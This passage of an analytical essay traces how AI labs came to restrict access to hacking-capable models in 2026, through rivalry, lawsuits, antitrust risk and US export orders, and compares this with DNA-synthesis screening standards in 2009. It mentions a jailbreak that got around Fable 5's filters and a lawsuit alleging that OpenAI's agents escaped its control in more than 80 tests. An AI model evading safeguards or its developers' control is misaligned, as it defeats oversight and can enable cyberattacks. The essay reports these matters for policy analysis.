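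The burden on ordinary customers is harder to explain as marketing. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios that the filters were deliberately conservative and would block some legitimate security work. Anthropic already had the publicity by then, and each blocked request annoyed a paying customer. A company interested only in attention would have made the filters as loose as it thought it could.

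Profit may explain the form of the restrictions better than their existence. While Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, it risked losing customers to OpenAI's filtered GPT-5.5. All three labs ended up with an arrangement that lets them charge the general public for most of a model's abilities and vetted organizations for the rest. Withholding a model completely earns nothing from the public, and neither Anthropic nor Google did it for long. Better safeguards would also explain why the labs widened access, but competition gave them a reason to do it quickly.

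### Why criticize first and restrict later?

A company with no comparable product loses no sales by criticizing a rival's restriction, and it may win over customers the rival has turned away. Once it has a similar model, it has to weigh the sales it would lose by restricting access against the blame it would face if something went wrong.

Suppose that restricting a model would cost a lab $50 million in sales, and that an open release has a 2% chance of leading to a major attack that the restriction would have prevented. If no other lab restricts its models, the attack would cost the lab $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The expected loss is

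0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

which is less than $50 million, so the lab releases the model. Now suppose that a rival has publicly restricted a similar model. After an attack, everybody would ask why this lab had ignored the warning, and the damage might be $4 billion. The expected loss becomes

0.02 × $4 billion = $80 million

and the lab restricts. The model is exactly as dangerous as before, and the lab may still think its rival overreacted. It could sincerely have criticized the restriction in one month and adopted it in the next.

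OpenAI's criticism appears to have been partly commercial. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes the memo in which Dresser discussed Anthropic's computing power. In the memo, which was about selling to businesses, she also wrote that Anthropic's story was built on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. She predicted that OpenAI's "positive message" would win over time. Anthropic had recently reported annualized revenue of $30 billion, compared with OpenAI's latest figure of $25 billion, and Dresser argued that Anthropic's accounting had inflated its number by about $8 billion. Both companies were considering stock-market listings.

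The memo shows that a senior executive treated Anthropic's caution as a weakness to exploit in the market. It doesn't show why OpenAI restricted its own models. The reasoning in the example above is an inference, since no public document records anyone at OpenAI thinking that way.

The example also fits OpenAI imperfectly, because the company already had a restricted model when Altman mocked Anthropic. If its motive was commercial, OpenAI was more likely advertising its own, larger scheme. Attacking Anthropic's "small group of elites" made OpenAI's identity checks look generous. On this reading, OpenAI didn't need to change its mind between the criticism and the restriction, because it was promoting its own kind of restriction over Anthropic's.

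Such criticism can still cause problems later. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, responded to the memo by asking the company's leaders to stop caricaturing Anthropic, saying that this encouraged tribalism when the labs urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

### What a lab could owe after an accident

Being blamed for an attack can cost a company money if the case goes to court. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

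Bonta makes two main legal claims. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which would violate California's Unfair Competition Law. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. He also alleges that OpenAI's way of developing models is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. Lawyers have used the same argument against polluters.

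The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users instead, the penalty would be $5 billion. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and those orders could matter more than the fines.

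OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In early December, the case was less than three weeks old and no court had tested the allegations.

This lawsuit can't have caused the access restrictions, because all three labs had introduced theirs before Bonta filed it. It also concerns what OpenAI's agents did during the company's own tests, which customer vetting would not have prevented. At most, the labs may have restricted access because they expected some kind of lawsuit.

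Fear of liability could nonetheless keep the restrictions in place and make them more alike. In an ordinary negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and what competitors do is evidence of that. If criminals misused an unrestricted model, their victims' lawyers would point to the labs that vet their users. Following the industry's custom helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win, because a court can decide that the whole industry has been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time.

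Bonta's deception claim creates a less helpful incentive, because a company is easier to accuse of lying when it has published detailed safety promises that prosecutors can compare with its conduct. Labs might respond by keeping their promises or by making vaguer ones.

### When is acting alike illegal?

Labs that agree on a restriction face another legal risk. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

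Most of the alleged coordination happened in public on a single day. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google responded favorably. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself for safety.

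US law makes the same distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't prohibit competitors from acting alike, even when they watch and adjust to each other. Two bakers who raise their prices in the same week break this law only if they agreed to do it.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the large regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their evidence was mainly that none of the companies had tried to compete in the others' regions. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its region. To get past the first stage of a case, plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, beyond parallel behavior that independent decisions would explain just as well.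 Lower courts therefore look for additional evidence, such as private meetings, or conduct that would have hurt a company unless it knew its rivals would do the same.

Based on public information, the access restrictions look like lawful parallel conduct. The labs introduced them months apart and on different terms. Anthropic withheld Mythos when no rival was withholding anything similar, so it evidently didn't need a promise from the others before acting. Each lab also had its own obvious reason to keep hacking tools away from criminals.

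The subscribers have somewhat more evidence, because one executive made a proposal and three others publicly welcomed it. They still have to persuade a judge that this amounted to a commitment. An executive can praise slowing down without promising to do it, and Altman's reply was mostly about safety requirements. He wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work, while Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December.

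If the subscribers proved an agreement, a good motive might not protect the companies from liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A narrow agreement, such as one on how to verify a customer's identity, would probably be easier to defend than one on how fast to improve products.

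Antitrust law also makes it harder to work out why the labs' restrictions are alike. A lab may lawfully copy the whole of a rival's announced scheme, but it takes a legal risk if it discusses the scheme with that rival and promises to adopt it. Labs that wanted a common standard would therefore have a good reason to publish their own rules and let the others follow. The public evidence would then look much the same as if the labs had never thought about a common standard.

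## How much of the convergence did governments impose?

OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their first access restrictions before any government pressure on the public record. In 2026, US officials pressed AI companies to limit access. Such pressure can make competitors behave alike without any agreement among them, if officials ask each company for the same thing. But officials seem to have become alarmed largely because of what Anthropic told them about Mythos.

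### From a warning to an executive order

David Sacks, who by June was co-leading President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Amodei for the government's interest. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks is a longtime critic of Anthropic, so "cyber weapon" may be his phrase rather than Amodei's. But he conceded that there was "some truth" to the alarm.

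Anthropic's dates fit this order of events. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) that it had spent ten weeks working with officials on what became the president's executive order, so the work began about April 21, two weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The talks included the Treasury, whose secretary, Scott Bessent, had been contacting AI developers about possible threats that spring, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

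In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examine their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed this since 2024. The agreements were voluntary and gave CAISI no say over who could buy a model. But the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a government able to block a lab's revenue could extract concessions, whatever it called the arrangement.

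Trump signed the executive order on June 2, giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", the most capable models. As the think tank IAPS explains, officials would assess whether a model qualified, use it for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also stated that this part did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

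The government's framework assumed that developers would give a new model to trusted partners before releasing it to the public, a practice that labs had already invented. Anthropic had done this in April, and OpenAI had its own version.

### The June 12 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

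The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a license to export something. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export, since a foreign customer of a hosted model never receives its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of its technology. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners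 from every country. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubted existing law covered it.

The government could reply that a foreign lab can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese labs doing this. But experts can sometimes reverse engineer ordinary software too, and export regulators have not treated that possibility as a release of the source code.

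### Did the order have a factual basis?

The administration argued that Fable 5's safeguards had failed. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the company had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the restricted model's full hacking ability.

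Anthropic described the same finding very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the order. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

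Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, took Anthropic's side. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed there was any factual basis for the action. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. This is one person's account of industry opinion, but O'Brien also reported that a broad group of technology experts had criticized the government's actions.

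Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find. It doesn't quite settle whether the same technique would have worked on flaws that were harder to find, which was the government's real worry. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had only unlocked requests within a safety margin, which are probably harmless but which Fable 5's filters block as a precaution. If so, the filter failed on the requests where a failure would do the least harm. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's account of the government's view, but misreporting it would have been risky while Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos.

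The jailbreak also doesn't explain the whole order. Only vetted partners in Glasswing had Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's filters was not an obvious reason to end those partners' access. CFR notes a rival account, in which Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. That would better explain why Commerce included Mythos 5 and based the restriction on nationality, but it remains a claim by unnamed people.

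Others suspected that the export order came from a grudge against Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right.

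The government's treatment of OpenAI adds to the suspicion, because within two weeks it treated OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted models in opposite ways, though both were for vetted defenders and about equally capable. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber while Anthropic's models were still offline, and expanded its partnerships in countries such as Japan, Germany and South Korea. The model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5.

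Peter Girnus, a security researcher and one of Anthropic's critics, offers a simpler explanation in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). He says that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that "takes you at your word". This makes Altman's April complaint about alarm as marketing more persuasive than it was at the time. Officials soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

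### How the models came back

On June 26, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. On June 30 it dropped the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is odd because the government had disclaimed any power of preclearance four weeks earlier.

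Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for government tests.

The dispute also pushed companies toward a common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion. A shared scale could make the labs' filters more alike, but each lab would still decide which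 customers to admit.

Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected US organizations even after the license requirement ended. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government about readmitting its other partners, including those abroad. By July, then, officials were influencing its customer list without a legal order.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of the government causing a restriction. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, OpenAI wrote that it had shown officials the model and its release plans in advance, and that it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" at their request. On X, Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

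OpenAI gave access to about 20 customers at first and did not name them. It said only that it had told the government who was participating, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving customers one by one. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI proposed customers and officials accepted or rejected them.

OpenAI's own rules didn't require such a small release of Sol. The company tested the model on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on. Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit, but it did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of Critical, the highest capability threshold in its safety framework.

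A model below Critical can still be dangerous. OpenAI also reported that on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had refused in April to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but in June OpenAI was ready to sell a model of roughly that skill to everyone, relying on filters that pause a suspicious answer while a second model reviews the conversation. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks.

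Although OpenAI chose the filters itself, the list of 20 customers was the government's decision. OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the phased release, writing that it was adding safeguards and releasing in phases because of the jump in ability and the uncertainty about use, since no threshold could capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But that uncertainty already existed when OpenAI was planning an open launch, so it can't be what changed the plan.

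OpenAI complied but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. Altman had made much the same complaint about Anthropic in April. OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wide release. Quartz (2026) reported that the company opened Sol to the public on July 9, after 13 days, with the administration's approval.

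OpenAI's agreement looks like coercive isomorphism, in which organizations become more alike under outside pressure. The pressure was informal, since no law required OpenAI to agree. But OpenAI had seen the Commerce Department shut down its rival's best models two weeks earlier, and Sam Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the launch.

### Voluntary testing or a license?

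| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| April | Officials discuss Mythos with Anthropic | None known |
| May | Google, Microsoft and xAI accept testing by CAISI | Voluntary agreements |
| June 2 | Trump orders a framework for testing advanced models | Binding on agencies, not on labs |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license before foreigners can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Binding on Anthropic until June 30 |
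| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers | Government request |
| July | Officials reportedly approve the labs' lists of partners | Voluntary, according to the White House |
| August | The administration completes the testing framework | Voluntary |

The July entry depends on two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. According to Constantin's summary in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), they said the administration had begun to dictate who could join Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. If they were right, the labs still vetted their customers but no longer made the final decision.

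The administration finished its framework by the early August deadline but has not published it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework sets out tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a lab that joins may share its models with foreign governments. The terms on which officials approved Sol's customers are also secret.

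In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that the result amounts to licensing because the administration decides what standards a new model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it. He thinks what the administration did to Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other lab. He worries that a president could use this power to favor allies, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election.

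The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), by an analyst at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. The administration's account also supports it. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and then received a binding order. This is the only publicly known refusal of such a request, and the order that followed makes it hard to regard later requests as optional.

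A real licensing system would publish its standards, allow appeals, and apply to everyone. As far as outsiders can tell, the system the administration built in 2026 did none of these things. Anthropic objected to the June order on these grounds, though it had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

### Laws that require a safety framework

California instead passed a public law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. xAI updated its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) on December 30, two days before the law took effect, and the document shows how much such a law standardizes.

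xAI copied its definition of catastrophic risk straight from the statute. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with the model's expert help. Other large developers in California have to address the same definition, so their documents naturally look more alike than they did in 2023.

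The law has much less effect on who may use a model. xAI wrote that it "may" reserve a model's full functions for trusted parties, and that it could make sense to give a risky model to selected users if this helped defenders more than attackers. It wrote this five weeks before OpenAI launched its trusted access program, so a third company was already familiar with the idea of giving defenders a head start. But xAI did not commit to it. It judged that its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional, and relied on training them to refuse plainly criminal requests.

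A company can therefore comply with California's law whether or not it vets its users. The state can hold a developer to a promise to restrict models above some threshold, but the developer decides whether to make that promise and picks the threshold. On cyberattacks, the law's definition covers models that attack without meaningful human supervision. That clause doesn't seem to cover a criminal who directs a model step by step to write an exploit, which is the danger that led the labs to check customers' identities.

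### Which restrictions did the government cause?

If government pressure explained the convergence, the restrictions should have followed the pressure and loosened when it eased. OpenAI's February program, Project Glasswing and GPT-5.4-Cyber all came before the talks that Anthropic dates to late April. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on April 30, when officials were already worried about Mythos, but no report links the announcement to that worry. Officials may have pressed the companies privately before April, since both had been working with government testers for almost two years. But if officials had demanded GPT-5.4-Cyber's restrictions, it would be surprising that they were left off its first list of users.

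The restrictions that lasted were mostly ones the labs had chosen. Most of what the government added in June was gone by mid-July, and the public had access to Fable 5 and Sol again. Export law did not require Anthropic to keep vetting Mythos users after June 30, but Anthropic was still doing so in October, under tiers it had designed itself. OpenAI also continued to limit its permissive variant to vetted users after opening Sol to the public.

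Fable 5's stricter filter is an exception, because Anthropic built it to get the model back online. Officials' role in approving partners may be another. Government pressure also never fully ended, so nobody has seen what the labs would do without it. Vetting customers costs a lab money, and labs might have let some of it lapse if the June order had not shown them what an angry government could do.

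The government's influence is hardest to judge at Google, which restricted access last. Google opened the Fairwind Program a month after the administration completed its framework, and it was taking part in the government's voluntary process when it held back Gemini 4 Argon. The public waited 13 days for Argon, the same as for Sol, but that could easily be a coincidence. Even if officials asked for the pause, Google had already been vetting Fairwind's users for four weeks, and nobody has reported that the government asked for the vetting.

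## How did gene-synthesis companies come to screen orders alike?

Companies that make DNA to order have vetted their customers since the early 2000s, mostly without being legally required to. In 2009 they disagreed about whether a human expert had to review suspicious orders. DNA2.0 and GeneArt, the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, proposed having software do it instead, but by the end of November both had committed to a standard that required review by a human expert.

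### What the companies sell and what they check

DNA is a chain of four chemical building blocks. Their order, called the sequence, carries the instructions for making a protein or even a whole virus. A customer orders a sequence on a company's website, and the company builds the DNA and ships it. In *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010), Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, counted some 50 companies selling gene-length DNA. Their customers mostly study how cells work or develop vaccines and medicines.

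Some DNA sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins. Scientists had recreated poliovirus by 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus by 2005. According to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from the US research consortium EBRC, a single piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless, but a skilled person might use it to reconstruct a virus or make a microbe more harmful. The industry came under much more scrutiny after a reporter for The Guardian had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment in 2006.

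Companies screen both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the order with a database of known pathogens and flags close matches. Many of these are false alarms, because harmless microbes share ordinary genes with dangerous ones. At most companies, an expert then works out whether the match is real and whether the buyer has a good reason to order the DNA. To screen the customer, companies confirm a name and an institution, check government lists of banned parties for the buyer, and ask what the DNA is for.

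Blue Heron Biotechnology, near Seattle, was one of the first companies to screen orders. It started with customer checks and added sequence screening after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. In July 2009, a Japanese government laboratory ordered genes from a recently discovered hemorrhagic fever virus, presumably to develop a vaccine. Blue Heron reviewed the order, judged it legitimate and filled it. By 2010 its system had flagged many pathogen sequences, but its experts had identified no customer with malicious intent. We can't tell from this record whether hardly anyone was trying to buy DNA for a weapon or whether the screening deterred people who would have tried.

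### The standards war of 2009

The companies had tried to coordinate before. In 2006 seven of them, including Blue Heron and GeneArt, formed a consortium and worked with the FBI on a system for reporting suspicious orders. The system was ready in October 2007, but the consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. In April 2007, five German companies founded a separate group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). They agreed not to compete on biosecurity, and by mid-2008 they were circulating a draft code of conduct.

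In August 2009, at a meeting in San Francisco, DNA2.0 and GeneArt announced a code of their own. Software would check each order against a predetermined list of sequences linked to disease, and the companies would update the list frequently. Supporters said this would be fast and cheap, since companies wouldn't have to pay experts to interpret close matches.

Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked the proposal in the journal Nature. "Now we have a standards war that is a race to the bottom," he said, in a passage reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists' hands*. He argued that one company with a lower standard could lead the others to lower theirs. Nature introduced him as someone studying the industry, but he was also involved in the dispute. Two months later, Lok mentioned in another Nature report, *Gene-makers put forward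 security standards*, that Maurer had helped develop the IASB code.

Tucker's account supports Maurer's on the main point. He writes that the automated proposal met considerable resistance because it was less capable than existing screening methods, and that its supporters had backed off by September. Instead of siding with the IASB, DNA2.0 and GeneArt began meeting secretly with other large suppliers to work out an alternative.

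The IASB finished its code in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on November 3. The code required a molecular biologist or similar expert to assess each match. If the match was real, the company could fill the order only after people had verified that the customer was legitimate. Attendees also argued about whether to require companies to work out what a requested gene does, which would help them judge the risk, but left this to each company.

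GeneArt attended the meeting, but DNA2.0 did not. GeneArt and Blue Heron said they were still evaluating the code, but both told Lok that their existing screening didn't differ much from it. John Mulligan, Blue Heron's chief scientific officer, doubted that everyone would sign the same document but predicted that "it's going to come to the same thing".

He was proved right within about two weeks. GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and published a protocol that also sent suspicious matches to a human expert. It requires members to refuse any order that encodes a complete infectious virus or working toxin from the US government's list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it considers most useful to terrorists. Members must also keep their records for at least eight years and report a customer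 to law enforcement if closer checks find grounds for suspicion.

Tucker found the two standards "remarkably similar". Some years later, Maurer called them substantively indistinguishable in his academic article *The New Self-Governance*. They differed mainly in who controlled them. Any company could help draft the IASB code, but five large suppliers wrote the IGSC protocol in private and kept the right to revise it. GeneArt and Blue Heron had refused to sign the IASB code because it gave technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies.

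| Standard, 2009 | Who wrote it | Who judges a close match | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IASB code | Five German companies, in open workshops | A human expert | Its members and at least one Chinese company adopted it |
| DNA2.0 and GeneArt proposal | The two largest suppliers | Software with a fixed list | Its supporters dropped it by September |
| IGSC protocol | Five large suppliers, in private | A human expert | It became the main industry standard |
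| Draft US guidance | An interagency working group | Mainly software that looks for select agents | The government issued a final version in 2010 |

### Why the cheaper standard lost

Maurer's explanation is that big customers can impose a standard on a whole industry. In *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2014), he argued that this works when suppliers have high fixed costs and thin profit margins, because they can't survive without a lot of orders. The big customers don't have to be unanimous. Suppose a DNA company needs $10 million in orders a year to cover its laboratory costs, and all customers together spend $100 million. If the customers who insist on screening spend $92 million of that, the remaining $8 million is too little to support even one company that doesn't screen.

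AstraZeneca, a drug company, was one such customer. It already required its DNA suppliers to follow the screening guidelines, and Maurer thinks Chinese companies adopted the IASB code to keep their access to Western buyers. But AstraZeneca only sent an observer to the IASB's final meeting and, by Maurer's account, carefully avoided endorsing any particular level of effort. Pressure from customers can therefore explain why suppliers had to screen in some way, but not why they settled on human review over software.

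Government pressure doesn't explain it either. An FBI official and a State Department official at the Cambridge meeting welcomed an industry standard. But on November 27, after the large companies had settled on human review, the US government published draft guidance that was less strict than either industry standard. Officials can't have forced the companies to adopt rules stricter than the government was proposing.

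Cost may have mattered less than the supporters of automation implied. Maurer calls the IASB process a significant burden because a biologist with a PhD might spend up to two hours on an order. But the average order cost about $10,000. If the biologist cost $100 an hour, a two-hour review would add $200, or 2% of the price. If only one order in 20 needed that review, the average added cost would be $10 per order, or 0.1%. The hourly rate and the share of orders reviewed are invented, but the example may help explain why Tucker considered screening cheap compared with the other costs of the business. Most companies already had people checking the matches, so it was hard to argue that the industry couldn't afford it.

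A better explanation, I think the evidence suggests, is embarrassment.

Under the automated proposal, companies would have publicly promised less than most were already doing, and a month later Nature reported on it as a matter of global biosecurity. In August, GeneArt had proposed dropping the human expert, but in November it described its own screening as close to a code that required one, so it probably had to change its position much more than its practice. OpenAI was in a similar situation in April 2026, when it criticized Anthropic's restriction while running a restricted program itself.

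Engelhardt and Maurer, in *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* (2012), also write that idealistic executives drove the industry's work on standards and that small companies consistently wanted stricter ones. Their economic model gives a good reason to distrust an industry that asks for strict rules, since established companies might propose a high standard to keep new competitors out. But in 2009 the two largest suppliers asked for the looser rule.

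### From voluntary guidance to purchasing rules

The draft US guidance recommended a method called Best Match, in which software finds the known sequence that most resembles the order and flags the order if that sequence belongs to a select agent. Critics at a scientific workshop in January 2010 objected that this ignored dangerous organisms that were not select agents. One participant warned that companies which had argued for fast, cheap screening would adopt the government's method and the others would have to follow to stay competitive.

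The final guidance, which the Department of Health and Human Services published that October, kept Best Match and remained voluntary. HHS described its recommendations as "baseline standards". The large companies kept human review, despite fears that they would drop it. But Maurer writes that many executives saw no need for further private standards once they were doing more than the government wanted, and that talks on new ones essentially stopped. His source is Markus Fischer, the chief architect of the losing IASB code, who had reason to be disappointed. The IGSC did update its protocol in 2017, but that is slow progress for such a fast-changing field.

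HHS broadened its guidance in 2023. The following year the Biden administration issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attest to screening. Tucker had suggested such a rule in 2010. The rule uses the government's buying power, a mild form of the coercive pressure described by sociologists who study isomorphism. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

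The United States still had no universal screening requirement in February 2026, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), although both administrations and members of Congress from both parties had said they wanted one. A company that sold only to privately funded customers could therefore decide for itself whether to screen orders.

### How many orders do companies screen?

IGSC's founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009), claimed that the consortium's five members had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The consortium gave the same figure in a 2018 announcement on SynBioBeta, an industry news site, and IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* (2023) also put the consortium's share of the industry at roughly 80%. The estimate stayed about the same even though the consortium had grown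 to 23 members by 2022. The newcomers may have been small, the market outside the consortium may have grown just as fast, or people may have kept repeating an old estimate.

ARI reports that experts think 20% of orders go unscreened. That figure may be the consortium's estimated 80% share subtracted from 100, rather than independent confirmation. The consortium's share doesn't measure how many orders are screened, because a company outside it may screen every order and a member may screen badly.

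There is even less evidence about how well members screen. The consortium tests companies when they join but, as of EBRC's 2022 report, did not test them again. No outside body checks that different suppliers are equally rigorous. King and Lenox found the same weakness in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, though nobody has done a comparable study of DNA companies. The IASB had planned annual certification and considered testing its members with fake orders.

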